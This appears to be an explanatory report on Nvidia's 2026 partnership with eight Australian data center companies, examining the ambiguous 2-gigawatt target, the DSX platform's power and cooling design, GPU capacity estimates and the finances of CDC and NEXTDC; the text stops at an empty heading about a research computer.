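# Nvidia's 2026 partnership with Australian data center companies

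## What Nvidia and its partners announced

On September 9, 2026, Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the processors used for current AI models, said it was working with eight companies to expand data center capacity in Australia. The eight are Firmus, Sharon AI, IREN, Megaport, ResetData, CDC, NEXTDC and AirTrunk. In a press release from Melbourne, Nvidia (2026) put the expansion at up to 2 gigawatts by 2027. The sites are to use DSX, Nvidia's platform for AI data centers, which covers building designs, computers, networking and software.

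Two gigawatts is roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors, according to *Nvidia signs eight Australian data centre partners for up to 2GW*, an article on the technology news site The Next Web (TNW). It is also more than the capacity of all the data centers then running in Australia. The wording of the release allows several readings of the number, so it is less clear what the companies have committed to do.

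### The basic terms

A data center is a building full of computers, with the power and cooling to keep them running. AI data centers use computers with GPUs (graphics processing units), chips first designed to draw images by doing many simple calculations at once. AI models need the same kind of calculation for training, which builds a model, and for inference, which runs it to answer requests. Nvidia calls a data center that does this work an AI factory.

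The company that owns a data center building often doesn't own the computers inside it. The *Data Centres Global Report 2025*, from the property consultancy Knight Frank, lists three usual arrangements. Under self-build, a very large cloud company (a "hyperscaler") such as Amazon or Microsoft builds and runs its own site. Under colocation, the owner rents out space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own computers. Under a powered shell arrangement, the tenant gets a finished building with electricity connected and fits it out.

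A neocloud is a newer kind of cloud company whose main business is renting out GPUs, which it buys and installs in its own building or somebody else's. Nvidia has a partner program for companies that rent out computing on its hardware, and it calls the members Nvidia Cloud Partners.

Nvidia said the partners would expand "land, power and shell," an industry term for the site, its electricity supply and the building before anyone installs computers.

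The industry measures data center capacity in megawatts (MW) of electrical power, or in gigawatts (GW) of 1,000 MW each. GRESB, which assesses the sustainability of property, defines a data center's capacity as the largest load of servers, storage and network equipment that its power and cooling systems can handle at the intended reliability. The computers usually draw less power than this maximum, and the glossary in Mandala's *Empowering Australia's Digital Future* (2024) uses the term "active IT load" for the power they draw at a given moment.

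Companies also measure capacity at different points. If a site can take 100 MW from the grid and needs 20 MW of that for cooling and other overheads, one company could correctly call it a 100 MW site and another an 80 MW site.

### Who does what

Nvidia said the partners will operate the AI factories, while it will deliver the DSX platform, computing, networking, software and "ecosystem support". It did not explain who pays for which part. The table gives each partner's role as Nvidia and the partners described it in the release.

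| Partner | Role |
| --- | --- |
| Firmus | Develops AI factories under its Project Southgate, for customers in Australia and the wider Asia-Pacific |
| Sharon AI | Is installing up to 68,000 Nvidia GPUs for startups, enterprises and research organizations |
| IREN | Develops sites and runs GPUs on them; is applying Nvidia's designs to its 800 MW Bundey campus in South Australia |
| Megaport | Runs a network business and offers computing, mainly for inference, through its subsidiary Latitude.sh |
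| ResetData | Runs an AI cloud for businesses, government and researchers who need their data to stay in Australia |
| CDC | Owns and runs data centers in Australia and New Zealand, with liquid cooling piped to the processors |
| NEXTDC | Owns and runs data centers, including liquid-cooled space for AI factories |
| AirTrunk | Builds powered shells with liquid cooling for dense AI equipment |

The list includes companies that provide buildings (CDC, NEXTDC and AirTrunk) and companies that provide computing and could rent space from them (Sharon AI and ResetData). If a neocloud puts its GPUs in a hall it rents from a colocation company, both can truthfully claim the same megawatts. Nvidia did not break the 2 GW down by company, so the release doesn't show whether it counted any megawatts twice.

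The word "operate" is also imprecise. In a powered shell, the tenant runs the computers, so AirTrunk's role in operating an AI factory must be quite different from IREN's.

Some coverage made the arrangement sound firmer than Nvidia's announcement did. TNW's headline described Nvidia as signing the eight companies, and techpartner.news' *NVIDIA expands AI infrastructure push with Australian data centre partners* (2026) described each partner as "committing to different elements of the buildout". Nvidia used the words "collaborating" and "partnering", and mentioned no contract with any of the companies.

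### What the 2 gigawatts could mean

In its headline, Nvidia wrote that the eight companies are "to Deliver Up to 2-Gigawatt Buildout by 2027", which sounds like finished capacity. In the opening paragraph, it used the figure more narrowly, for the expansion of "land, power and shell capacity" that could host several generations of AI factories. Under that wording, the partners could reach 2 GW with powered buildings that don't have GPUs yet. Nvidia also didn't specify whether the figure counts the whole site or only the power available to computers, or whether "by 2027" means before that year begins or before it ends.

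News reports differed on how much capacity the projects would add and how certain it was. Reuters' one-sentence item *Nvidia teams up with Australian partners to build AI factory capacity* (2026) said the projects "could support" up to 2 GW. Michael West Media's *AI powerhouse NVIDIA partners with eight Aussie firms* said the buildout "could reach" 2 GW, enough for around 1.5 million homes. A longer Reuters story, published by KSL as *Nvidia plans major expansion of data centre capacity in Australia*, said the expansion "would more than double" the nation's current load. David Braue made the most definite claim in Information Age's *Australia now the world's third-largest data centre market* (2026), writing that the group would add 2 GW by next year, although Nvidia didn't promise that.

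The "more than double" comparison uses a baseline of 1.6 GW, which Reuters took from the lobby group Data Centres Australia, citing the research firm DC Byte. DC Byte normally counts "live" capacity, which the glossary to its *Global Data Centre Index* (2024) defines as the power that operational halls can provide to computers, whether or not anyone has rented the space. Spare electricity doesn't count if the hall couldn't cool the extra servers. DC Byte measures power arriving from the utility in a different unit, the megavolt-ampere. The 1.6 GW is therefore the power the computers could draw, not "load" in the sense of electricity in use.

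The figure fits the firm's other counts. DC Byte (2026) gave 1.4 GW for the end of 2025, and *Australia data centre forecast flags phantom demand* (Tarre, 2026) reported a current figure of 1.5 GW in April. *Australia Data Centre Pipeline* (Sean, 2026), an article on the newsletter site Second Order, reported the next count as 1.6 GW across 163 sites, using data to September 30. The property company JLL put all current Australian data centers at only 1.2 GW, as Information Age reported the day after Nvidia's announcement. On either firm's count, 2 GW of new, working capacity would more than double the total.

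If Nvidia's partners had 2 GW running by the end of 2027, Australia's capacity would rise from 1.6 GW to 3.6 GW. On October 30, seven weeks after Nvidia's announcement, DC Byte and Data Centres Australia forecast that it would reach 3.9 GW by 2030, as Braue reported in Information Age's *Data centre builders abandon Sydney* (2026). Nvidia's partners alone would have to deliver most of that growth, about three years early. Their 2 GW is equivalent to twenty sites of 100 MW, and Australia has only four sites larger than 100 MW.

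The construction figures point the same way. Operators switched on only 0.1 GW between April and the end of September, and Sean gives 0.4 GW as the amount under construction nationwide. A further 5.2 GW was "committed". In DC Byte's usage this generally means that a project has its land, power and approvals, though not necessarily a customer. (Mandala uses the same word for capacity that a customer has contracted or bought, so "committed" totals from different reports may not be comparable.)

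The timetable is physically possible but looks very unlikely to be met. DC Byte's rule of thumb is that fitting out an existing shell takes three to six months, and that a project that has not started construction might take one to two years. Even if everything under construction belonged to Nvidia's program, another 1.6 GW would have to go from committed to running in about 14 months.

CDC's numbers are a reason to be cautious about all of these totals. Greg Boorer, its chief executive, said in Nvidia's release that CDC had 800 MW under construction across Australia and New Zealand. That is twice what DC Byte found under construction by all operators in Australia. Some of the 800 MW may be in New Zealand, but most of the gap is probably due to different definitions. DC Byte counts a project as under construction only while contractors are installing its mechanical and electrical plant, so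 it excludes sites where they are still pouring concrete. CDC may also be counting total power, while DC Byte counts power for computers.

It is also unclear how much of the 2 GW is new. Nvidia wrote that the partners "are already investing" in DSX AI factories, and at least one of the projects predates the announcement. In October 2025 Firmus, already working with Nvidia, said that it was building in Melbourne and Tasmania for Project Southgate, whose first stage would provide 150 MW at a cost of A$4.5 billion (US$2.9 billion), according to Energy Connects' *Nvidia Partners in $2.9 Billion Australia Data Center Drive* (2025). Firmus said Southgate could grow to 1.6 GW by 2028. With the 800 MW at Bundey and CDC's 800 MW, the ambitions of three partners come to 3.2 GW, before counting the other five. The target must therefore be only part of what the eight companies hope to build, and Nvidia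 did not specify which part.

According to TNW, the capacity is not new, and Nvidia's contribution was to name it as a single program with a target. That seems broadly right for the projects with a public history, though the release is too vague to rule out new sites. The 2 GW figure is probably an upper limit on the powered sites and buildings, including existing projects, that the eight partners could have ready, or well under way, for Nvidia's hardware by the end of 2027. A much smaller buildout would also be consistent with "up to".

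Tarre reported that Data Centres Australia's April study with DC Byte used the term "phantom demand" for projects that enter market discussions but are never completed. The October count put the entire national pipeline at 26.8 GW, most of it at an early stage.

### What the release leaves out

In the sharpest criticism, TNW's writer argued that four details missing from the announcement determine "whether two gigawatts is a plan or a headline": a timetable for each site, a capital commitment, a customer, and any information on generation.

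The text supports the criticism about the timetable and the money. It gives only one completion date, 2027, for the whole buildout, and it mentions no sum of money.

Nvidia's announcement quoted Atlassian as well as Heidi, the healthcare startup that TNW described as the only customer-side voice. Heidi's technology chief, Yu Liu, talked about building on Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open models. Guihong Cao, a head of engineering at Atlassian, talked about the software company's use of Nvidia's computing and models. ResetData's joint chief executive named a third user, the ProCan team at the Children's Medical Research Institute, as an example of researchers with access to high-performance computing.

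None of the three, however, said it would rent any of the 2 GW. Cao came closest, expecting Australia's AI infrastructure to play "an increasingly important role" in Atlassian's work. TNW is right that the release names no customers, if "customer" means a tenant with a contract for the new capacity. Such tenants may still exist. Suppliers don't usually announce their partners' leases, and the listed companies among the eight report major contracts to their own investors.

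TNW overstated a good point about electricity. The release does mention generation. Nvidia said that the expansion would support "additional power generation projects", and Boorer said that CDC's facilities use 100% renewable electricity. But Nvidia named no generation project, and the release doesn't identify the power stations that would supply 2 GW of AI factories. Boorer was describing CDC's facilities, not the other seven companies' sites, and he didn't explain how CDC arrives at 100%.

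Nvidia ended the document with a forward-looking-statement notice, which marks its projections as uncertain. US securities law gives such statements a "safe harbor" that shields the company from some investor lawsuits if the projections prove wrong. Almost every large American company includes such a notice, so it is not a sign of particular doubt about Australia. The statements covered include Nvidia's expectations about "expanding capacity in Australia", and Nvidia disclaimed any obligation to update them. It does not appear to have updated them by early December 2026, when there was no sign of a revised target from Nvidia or a list of sites with dates.

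## The DSX platform and what it puts in a building

DSX is mostly a set of designs and software for running as many Nvidia GPUs as possible on a fixed supply of electricity. An operator can usually buy GPUs sooner than it can get a larger grid connection, so Nvidia judges a design by how much computing it gets from each megawatt.

The newest hardware for these sites is Vera Rubin NVL72, a computer the size of a large cabinet, called a rack. Each rack has 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, the general-purpose processors that work alongside the GPUs. Nvidia said on November 17, 2026, that the system had shipped. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that it brought in US$20 billion that quarter.

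### From the grid to the chip

A large data center takes power from the grid at high voltage. Transformers at the site's substation step the voltage down, and smaller ones near the computer halls reduce it to a few hundred volts. Heavy conductors then carry alternating current to the racks. Batteries and generators provide backup power if the supply fails.

Chips run on direct current at around one volt, so the rack has to convert the power it receives. Units called power shelves first convert AC to DC, and converters on the circuit boards then lower the voltage to the level the chips need. Flex's datasheet, *Power shelf for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, lists an input of 346 to 480 volts AC and a maximum output of 110 kW DC. Nvidia gives 227 kW as the highest power rating of a Vera Rubin rack, so a rack at that level needs at least three shelves.

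In a sample budget for a 100 MW site, Nvidia left 60 MW for useful AI work. It assigned 20 MW to cooling and other overheads, 10 MW to losses in the racks, and 10 MW to failures, restarts and checkpointing (saving the state of a training run so that it can resume).

The usual measure of overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total power divided by the power that reaches its IT equipment. The sample budget implies a PUE of 1.25, but Nvidia assumes a much more optimistic 1.1 when it calculates how many GPUs fit in a megawatt.

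### From the chip to the outside air

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. In a Vera Rubin rack, a mixture of 75% water and 25% propylene glycol carries the heat away, according to Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*. The mixture flows through cold plates fixed to the processors, entering at up to 45°C and leaving at about 55°C. To remove 227 kW of heat with a 10-degree rise, nearly 6 liters must flow through the rack every second.

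This liquid stays in a closed loop between the racks and a coolant distribution unit, a heat exchanger that passes the heat to a second loop running to equipment outside the building. There, a dry cooler (a large radiator) can release the heat to the air by itself in cool weather, but may need a chiller (a refrigeration machine) in hot weather.

A dry cooler can't bring a liquid below the temperature of the outside air, which is why the 45°C limit is useful. If the chips needed coolant at 20°C, chillers would have to run for much of the year in most of Australia. Cooling computers with warm liquid is an old idea that Nvidia has extended to a whole site. TechRadar noted that IBM cooled a prototype supercomputer in Zurich with 60°C liquid 16 years earlier.

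Earlier Nvidia racks cooled the main processors with liquid and everything else with air. Vera Rubin racks have no fans, though the building still needs some air conditioning. Nvidia's site design includes a separate, colder loop for air-cooled support equipment.

Nvidia's estimates of how often the chillers will run differ. In *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, Ali Heydari, its director of data center cooling, estimated "maybe 1% of the year" in some climates. But in its design documentation, Nvidia wrote that a site in Arizona may need supplementary cooling for much of the year, and chillers in the hottest conditions. The documentation is probably the better guide, since engineers plan from it. A site in Tasmania should need chillers much less often than one in inland South Australia, where summer days can pass 40°C.

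Even a chiller that seldom runs needs electrical capacity reserved for it. In Nvidia's design, the wiring and controls let the computers use that capacity whenever the chillers are off.

### The parts of DSX

On May 31, 2026, Nvidia added MaxLPS and DSX OS to the four existing parts of its DSX platform (Nvidia, 2026). It still listed the same six parts in December.

| Part | What it takes in | What it does |
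| --- | --- | --- |
| DSX Reference Design | The choice of GPU generation | Sets out a tested design for the building, power, cooling, computers, network and storage |
| DSX Sim | Models of the planned site and its equipment | Simulates the site as a "digital twin" so that engineers can find faults before construction |
| DSX Flex | Requests from the grid and the site's commitments to its utility | Turns them into a power target for a set period, and reports back on the response |
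| DSX Exchange | Power targets and readings from cooling and electrical equipment | Carries them between systems in a common format |
| DSX MaxLPS | The site's power budget and live readings from the GPUs | Sets a power limit for each GPU; also includes rules for designing the site |
| DSX OS | Information about servers and the jobs on them | Manages updates, faults, scheduling and the separation of customers |

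MaxLPS stands for Maximum Land Power Shell, after the industry term for a site without computers. Some Nvidia material uses an older name, DSX Max-Q, for the power-management part. The older name is easy to confuse with MaxQ, now the name of a GPU power setting.

DSX Sim covers both the building and the computers. One of its tools, DSX Air, simulates servers, networks and storage. Martin wrote in *NVIDIA DSX Air Boosts Time to Token With Accelerated Simulation*, on Nvidia's blog, that simulation cuts deployment from months to days. This can only apply to setting up the computers, because a substation still has to be built, even if simulation may prevent an expensive mistake in it.

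Operators don't have to use all of DSX, so "built on DSX" could mean anything from a complete Nvidia design to a few pieces of software. In May, Nvidia named Firmus and IREN among the cloud companies deploying Sim, MaxLPS and DSX OS. In September, it didn't specify which DSX components the other six Australian partners would use.

A more complete product, the DSX POD, followed in October. *Nvidia's Berlin GTC* (Patrizio, 2026) describes it as a factory-built modular data center. It holds seven Vera Rubin racks with their cooling, electrical and network equipment, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA научилась разворачивать ИИ-ЦОД за две недели вместо полугода* (2026). That makes 504 GPUs per POD.

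### How software caps the power

Without power management, an operator has to reserve each rack's maximum power in case all the racks draw it at once. Most of the time, some of that power is unused. Nvidia's Dynamic Power Software, the core of MaxLPS, lets other racks use it.

According to Nvidia, the software repeats a loop every few seconds. GPUs report their power draw, and the software compares the total with the budget, finds GPUs that are below their allowance, and raises the limits of others that could use more. It sends each new limit to a small management chip in the server, which applies it. If the site's budget falls, the software lowers the limits, which slows the GPUs but doesn't move or cancel customers' jobs.

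The same loop can respond to the grid. Suppose a utility asks a site to cut its load by 10 MW for an hour. DSX Flex turns the request into a target, DSX Exchange passes it on, and the power software lowers the GPUs' limits until the site meets the target. Nvidia has a multi-megawatt pilot of this in California with the software company Emerald AI and the utility Silicon Valley Power, but its announcement included no results.

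Hardware has to handle load changes that are too fast for a loop of several seconds. In training, thousands of GPUs start and stop calculating together, so a site's load can jump within milliseconds. For the GB300, a rack from the Blackwell generation that preceded Rubin, Nvidia described a combination of power caps, energy storage and "GPU burn", in which the GPUs keep drawing power so that the load doesn't drop too suddenly. Circuit breakers and other electrical protection are still needed for safety, because the power software responds to emergencies only on a best-effort basis.

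Nvidia has published two measured results for MaxLPS, both for inference. On a Blackwell-generation GB200 rack running the open model Kimi-K2.5, MaxLPS cut the power reserved per rack from 125 kW to 90 kW, so 39% more racks could share the same supply. On a Vera Rubin rack running another open model, DeepSeek-R1, it cut the figure from 136 kW to 101 kW, which would allow 35% more racks. The amount of work done stayed the same in both tests.

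The Vera Rubin result is hard to interpret because its starting point of 136 kW is far below the 227 kW rating. It is even below the 156 kW that Nvidia's October datasheet lists for a rack under MaxLPS, as reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Kyber Galaxy* (2026). Nvidia didn't explain the gap. The test may have used a workload that never loaded the GPUs heavily, in which case a busier site would save less.

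Nvidia's headline figure, "up to 40% more GPUs" in the same power, is a projection. It can be roughly reconstructed from the company's other numbers:

- At a PUE of 1.1, one megawatt leaves about 909 kW for IT equipment.
- With 227 kW reserved per rack (the "MaxP" setting), that supports four racks, or 288 GPUs.
- Nvidia's figure with MaxLPS is 400 GPUs, which is 39% more.

But an operator could put every rack on the fixed MaxQ setting, which the datasheet lists at 187 kW. The same megawatt would support up to 350 GPUs without any dynamic software. MaxLPS adds perhaps 15% to 20% over that baseline, depending on how much power the network needs. Much of the advertised gain therefore comes from running GPUs below their maximum, which operators could do without MaxLPS.

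Training also leaves less room for savings than inference does. Nvidia advises builders to provide space, cooling and network capacity for the full number of racks but to install fewer at first if the site will mainly train models. According to the MaxLPS documentation, the power software was still a developer preview. In an earlier notice, Nvidia restricted it to customers working directly with its engineers. Partners opening sites in 2027 would be among the first to rely on it at scale.

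### Why the GPUs need a fast network

A large training run divides one model and its data among thousands of GPUs. At every step the GPUs must exchange results before they can continue, so one slow connection can keep all of them waiting while they continue to draw power. Inference usually needs fewer GPUs per job, but large models still run across many.

Within a Vera Rubin rack, the GPUs communicate over NVLink, Nvidia's short-range connection. According to Nvidia, NVLink gives each GPU 3 terabytes per second, while the network between racks gives it 0.45. Moving data to another rack is almost seven times slower, so engineers try to keep the heaviest traffic inside one rack.

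Nvidia sells both Quantum InfiniBand and Spectrum-X Ethernet for connecting racks. InfiniBand comes from supercomputing. An InfiniBand device sends data only when the next one has signaled that it has room, so congestion almost never causes data loss. Quantum switches can also add up results from many GPUs as the data passes through, which reduces traffic.

Ethernet is the standard in nearly all other data centers, and many companies make equipment for it. An ordinary Ethernet switch discards data when it has too much to handle, and the sender must resend it. The delay hardly matters for a web page, but in a training run it can leave thousands of GPUs idle. Spectrum-X reduces the problem by spreading data over whichever paths are free and slowing senders down before queues build up. It also suits a cloud company with many customers on one network and staff who already know Ethernet.

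InfiniBand is the traditional choice for a single large training cluster, though some very large clusters now use Ethernet. Sharon AI is installing both, and Nvidia didn't say how many of Sharon AI's 68,000 GPUs will use each.

### Can one building host several generations?

Nvidia said the Australian sites would be able to host "multiple generations" of its hardware. That is easy to believe of the land and the building, but more doubtful of the equipment between the grid connection and the chips, because the power each rack needs is rising quickly.

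| | GB200 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Kyber rack (Rubin Ultra) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status in December 2026 | In use | Shipping | Planned for late 2027, possibly 2028 |
| GPUs per rack | 72 | 72 | 144 |
| Power per rack | About 125 kW | 156 to 227 kW | Up to 600 kW (2025 figure) |
| Cooling | Liquid and air | Liquid, up to 45°C at the inlet | Liquid; no public temperature found |

The Kyber figures are the least certain. The 600 kW figure dates from a mockup that Nvidia showed in March 2025, which Tom's Hardware described in *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure*. Nvidia also used to say that Kyber would connect 576 GPUs, but Voltgrid News reports 144. The numbers probably differ because Nvidia previously counted each piece of silicon in a package as a separate GPU.

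The date is also in dispute. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) cited the research firm SemiAnalysis, which blamed the delay on problems with a circuit board inside the rack. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that the company's roadmap was "on track", without mentioning Kyber.

A hall with 10 MW for computers could power 80 racks at 125 kW, 44 at 227 kW or 16 at 600 kW. The total power and heat are the same in each case, so the operator could keep the grid connection, the main transformers and probably most of the outdoor cooling equipment. Inside the hall, however, each Kyber rack would need almost five times the electricity and cooling of a GB200 rack. The operator would have to replace or rearrange cables, pipes and coolant distribution units, and might have to strengthen the floor.

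Kyber will also use a higher voltage. At around 50 volts, a common level inside today's racks, 600 kW requires a current of 12,000 amps and a great deal of copper to carry it. At 800 volts, the current is 750 amps, so Nvidia plans to supply Kyber with 800-volt direct current. An operator may not have to rewire a whole hall, since Nvidia is developing a separate power rack. TechNews' *NVIDIA 800V Power Rack 成 Vera Rubin 選用方案，預估至 Rubin Ultra 世代擴大採用* (2026) reported the research firm TrendForce's forecast that the power rack would be optional for Vera Rubin and more common from Rubin Ultra onward.

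Nvidia says that the different racks in its current Vera Rubin family share the same power, cooling and mechanical limits. This supports the case for easy upgrades, but it doesn't cover later generations. Nvidia calls its reference designs "generation-specific" and warns builders that physical infrastructure is difficult to change later.

So "multiple generations" is a fair description of land, power and shell, if "power" means the connection and the main electrical plant. The phrase doesn't mean that an operator can swap old racks for new ones without refitting the hall. A hall that opens in 2027 will probably start with Vera Rubin, so its owner may not have to pay for a major refit for several years.

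### How many GPUs would fit in 2 gigawatts?

Nvidia gave no total number of GPUs for the Australian buildout, but it can be estimated from another project with a published power capacity and chip count. Firmus plans a 360 MW campus in Batam, Indonesia, with access to 170,000 Nvidia chips through 2028, according to *Nvidia-backed Firmus will build a 360MW AI data centre in Indonesia* (Stanciuc, 2026). If the 360 MW covers everything on the site, that is about 2.1 kW per GPU. At the same ratio, 2 GW would power roughly 940,000 GPUs, and Sharon AI's 68,000 would need about 144 MW.

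The number of GPUs per megawatt varies considerably between designs. Nvidia puts 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100 MW site with MaxLPS. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* describes a unit of 1,152 GPUs for every 5 MW, with cooling for the full 227 kW per rack.

| Basis | Power per GPU | GPUs in 2 GW | Power for 68,000 GPUs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firmus's Batam plan | 2.1 kW | 940,000 | 144 MW |
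| Nvidia's 100 MW site with MaxLPS | 2.5 kW | 800,000 | 170 MW |
| Supermicro's 5 MW unit | 4.3 kW | 460,000 | 295 MW |

Batam's ratio of power to GPUs looks too low for Vera Rubin. Even at 156 kW per rack, 170,000 of these GPUs would need 368 MW before any cooling or networking between racks. Firmus may use some older GPUs. A GB200 rack at 125 kW works out to 1.7 kW per GPU, or about 2.1 kW with a 20% overhead. The chips may also not all run at the same time or in the same place. With only Vera Rubin racks, 2 GW of total site power would more plausibly support 460,000 to 800,000 GPUs.

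The number of GPUs also depends on whether the 2 GW includes cooling and other overheads. If it covers only IT equipment, Nvidia's design would fit about 880,000 GPUs. Later hardware would lower that number, because a Kyber rack needs 600 kW for 144 GPUs, or 4.2 kW per GPU before overheads, although each of those GPUs should do much more work.

All of these figures assume that the halls are full, which Nvidia's target doesn't require.

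### Dependence on one supplier

An operator that adopts all of DSX gets its processors, network, power management and much of its operating software from one company. *AI factories become infrastructure systems, not server clusters*, an article on the trade site techedt.com, argues that Nvidia now defines how operators simulate, connect and manage their sites, in addition to selling equipment. If Nvidia raised its prices or fell behind a competitor, switching would be expensive. AMD, Google and Amazon design rival AI processors, but a site planned around Nvidia's racks might need new cooling connections, power equipment and software to use those processors.

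Nvidia also has a financial interest in its design advice, because it sells GPUs and MaxLPS lets a site of fixed size hold up to 40% more of them. The advice can still be good for operators, but they should compare it with the cost of running fewer GPUs at higher power.

Nvidia argues that a common standard saves time. If the makers of cooling units, power equipment and software all work to one design, nobody has to create custom connections for each site. The clearest example is the DSX POD, which, according to ServerNews, Nvidia says can go into service in as little as 14 days, compared with about six months for a conventional installation. The 14 days begin only when the site is ready, so they exclude the grid connection, which is often the slowest part.

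Nvidia also argues that standard equipment keeps its value. Because so many developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, an owner who loses one customer can rent the same GPUs to another. Software updates can also make the GPUs more productive as they age. Raj Mirpuri, a vice president at Nvidia, called AI factories built with such equipment "fungible and durable".

"Fungible" seems right as long as demand for Nvidia GPUs stays strong, but "durable" is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's own marketing claim that Vera Rubin will produce up to ten times as many tokens (the small units of text that AI models process) per megawatt as GB200. If a site can't get more power and the next generation brings anything like the same improvement, its owner will have a strong reason to remove working GPUs early.

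Nvidia publishes the code for much of DSX OS and for DSX Exchange, so other companies can inspect and adapt it. But the detailed reference designs require a partner account, and the power software's list of supported hardware contains only Nvidia products.

The risk also depends on what a company owns. A neocloud that has borrowed to buy Nvidia GPUs is exposed to their resale value and to Nvidia's next release. The owner of a powered shell has a building and a grid connection that a tenant using non-Nvidia processors could use, perhaps after a refit.

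## CDC, NEXTDC and AirTrunk: the owners of the buildings

CDC, NEXTDC and AirTrunk are the three of Nvidia's eight partners that own data center buildings and lease out space in them. CDC and NEXTDC together run about 750 MW in Australia, nearly half of the 1.6 GW that DC Byte counted nationally. Their construction schedules are therefore some of the best evidence on how much of Nvidia's 2 GW could exist by the end of 2027.

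### How a building earns money

An owner first buys land and arranges a grid connection, which can take years and brings in no revenue. It then builds in stages, mostly after customers have signed. At NEXTDC's M3 site in Melbourne, 60 MW of a planned 225 MW was ready on June 30, 2026, and the rest was under construction, according to the company's *FY26 Results Presentation* (2026).

Customers sign contracts for space well before they can use it. By July, NEXTDC had contracts for 740 MW but had built only 288 MW and was billing customers for 175 MW.

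The owner has to finance the gap between what it spends and what it earns. NEXTDC expects to spend A$5.25 billion to A$5.75 billion on construction, land and equipment in the year to June 2027, according to its *FY26 Record Results and Record FY27 Growth Guidance* (2026). That is about 14 times its expected operating earnings before interest, tax and depreciation for the year. Lenders accept this because the leases are long and the tenants are usually large companies with good credit.

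NEXTDC aims for its hyperscale sites to earn more than 10% of their original cost each year. CDC sold bonds in mid-2026 at about 6.1% for six years and 6.6% for ten, according to Infratil's *Investor newsletter* (2026). The difference between those rates is the core of the business. Suppose an owner builds a A$1 billion data center with A$600 million of debt at 6.5%:

- At a 10% yield, the building earns A$100 million a year.
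- Interest takes A$39 million.
- The remaining A$61 million is a return of about 15% on the owner's own A$400 million, before tax and head-office costs.

If the interest rate were 8.5% instead, the owner's return would fall to about 12%, so the investment depends on interest rates as well as on demand for AI.

In both colocation and a powered shell, the tenant buys the GPUs or leases them from a finance company. A colocation owner pays for and installs the cooling, backup power and electrical distribution, while the tenant of a powered shell does most of that itself.

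This fit-out is a large part of the cost. By June 2026, NEXTDC had spent A$5.0 billion on land and buildings and A$4.2 billion on fit-out. The A$5.0 billion includes land that NEXTDC hasn't built on yet, so fit-out is probably at least half the cost of a finished site. An owner of powered shells needs much less capital per megawatt but also has less to charge for.

The largest contracts don't fully fit either category. NEXTDC has let M3 and S4, a site under construction in Sydney, to one customer each, and now accounts for both as property leases. It also plans to spend up to A$500 million this financial year on fit-out for customers, who will reimburse it. Large customers also pay less per megawatt. NEXTDC's annual revenue per megawatt fell from A$4.3 million to A$3.9 million in the year to June 2026, as hyperscale customers came to account for more than 70% of its billed capacity.

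### CDC

CDC opened its first campus in Canberra in 2008. Infratil, a listed New Zealand investment company, owned 49.69% of CDC on September 30, 2026. The other main shareholders in 2025 were the Future Fund, which is Australia's sovereign wealth fund, and the Commonwealth Superannuation Corporation, which manages pensions for federal employees. CDC itself is not listed, but Infratil reports on it every quarter.

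The regional figures in Infratil's *CDC Independent Valuation* (2026), published in July, show how much of CDC's capacity is in Australia.

| Region | Running, June 30, 2026 (MW) | Under construction (MW) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New South Wales | 220 | 560 |
| Victoria | 130 | 230 |
| Australian Capital Territory | 120 | 0 |
| Rest of Australia | 0 | 20 |
| **Australia** | **470** | **810** |
| New Zealand | 80 | 0 |

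The "more than 550 MW" that Greg Boorer, CDC's chief executive, gave in Nvidia's release includes 80 MW in New Zealand, but the 800 MW under construction is all in Australia. The figures exclude cooling and other overheads because Infratil now reports "leasable" capacity, meaning power for customers' computers.

The gap between CDC's figure and DC Byte's national count is therefore most likely due to when each starts counting a site as under construction. CDC starts when development begins, much earlier than DC Byte, and counts the site until it meets the customer's service milestones.

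Older CDC figures aren't comparable with these. Until mid-2026 Infratil reported "built" capacity, which also covered backup equipment and power losses. By that measure CDC had 680 MW running in March 2026, compared with 460 MW for the same buildings by the new measure.

CDC plans to add 2,490 MW of data center capacity in Australia by 2040. Some would go on land it already owns, but the total includes early-stage sites whose location and size could change.

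#### Sites and customers

Most of CDC's current construction is at Marsden Park in Sydney's northwest and Laverton in Melbourne's west. When the NSW Government approved the A$3.1 billion Marsden Park project, it called it the biggest data center in the Southern Hemisphere (*Southern Hemisphere's biggest data centre gets the green light*). CDC had finished the first of six buildings there by March 2026. The first Laverton building opened in October, according to Infratil's *Interim results for the period ended 30 September 2026*. CDC's other Australian campuses are at Eastern Creek in Sydney, Brooklyn in Melbourne, Maddington in Perth (under construction), and Hume, Fyshwick and Beard in Canberra.

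CDC's largest customer, an unnamed American company, signed a contract for 555 MW in May 2026. CDC (2026) called it the largest data center contract in Australia's history. CDC describes it as a 30-year contract, but that includes up to 20 years of renewal options, so the customer may have committed to only ten.

The capacity is due in CDC's 2028 and 2029 financial years, which run from April 2027 to March 2029. Much of it could therefore arrive after Nvidia's 2027 target. CDC's smaller customers include Firmus, which rents space from it in Melbourne.

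With this contract and others, CDC has sold 1.1 GW of capacity, but customers had deployed only 350 MW by September. Infratil expects the full 1.1 GW to produce operating earnings of A$2.2 billion a year. CDC earned A$339 million in the six months to September, 84% more than a year earlier. More than 90% of its revenue comes from customers with investment-grade credit.

#### Funding

CDC has raised money from several sources in 2026. Its shareholders put in A$500 million in February, and in March it was arranging to increase its bank debt to A$2.1 billion, according to Infratil's *CDC investor presentation and guidance update* (2026). In April Moody's gave it an investment-grade credit rating of Baa2. CDC then sold A$1 billion of hybrid bonds, which combine features of debt and equity, and A$700 million of ordinary bonds. By August it was also seeking at least US$400 million from private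 lenders in the United States.

Net debt rose by almost A$1 billion in three months, to A$6.0 billion at the end of June. An independent valuer put the shareholders' equity at A$18.5 billion.

CDC's value fell slightly between June and September, to A$18.45 billion, even though it signed more customers and advanced its building program. According to the October edition of Infratil's *CDC Independent Valuation*, higher expected interest costs canceled out that progress.

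#### MAVERIC, a research computer

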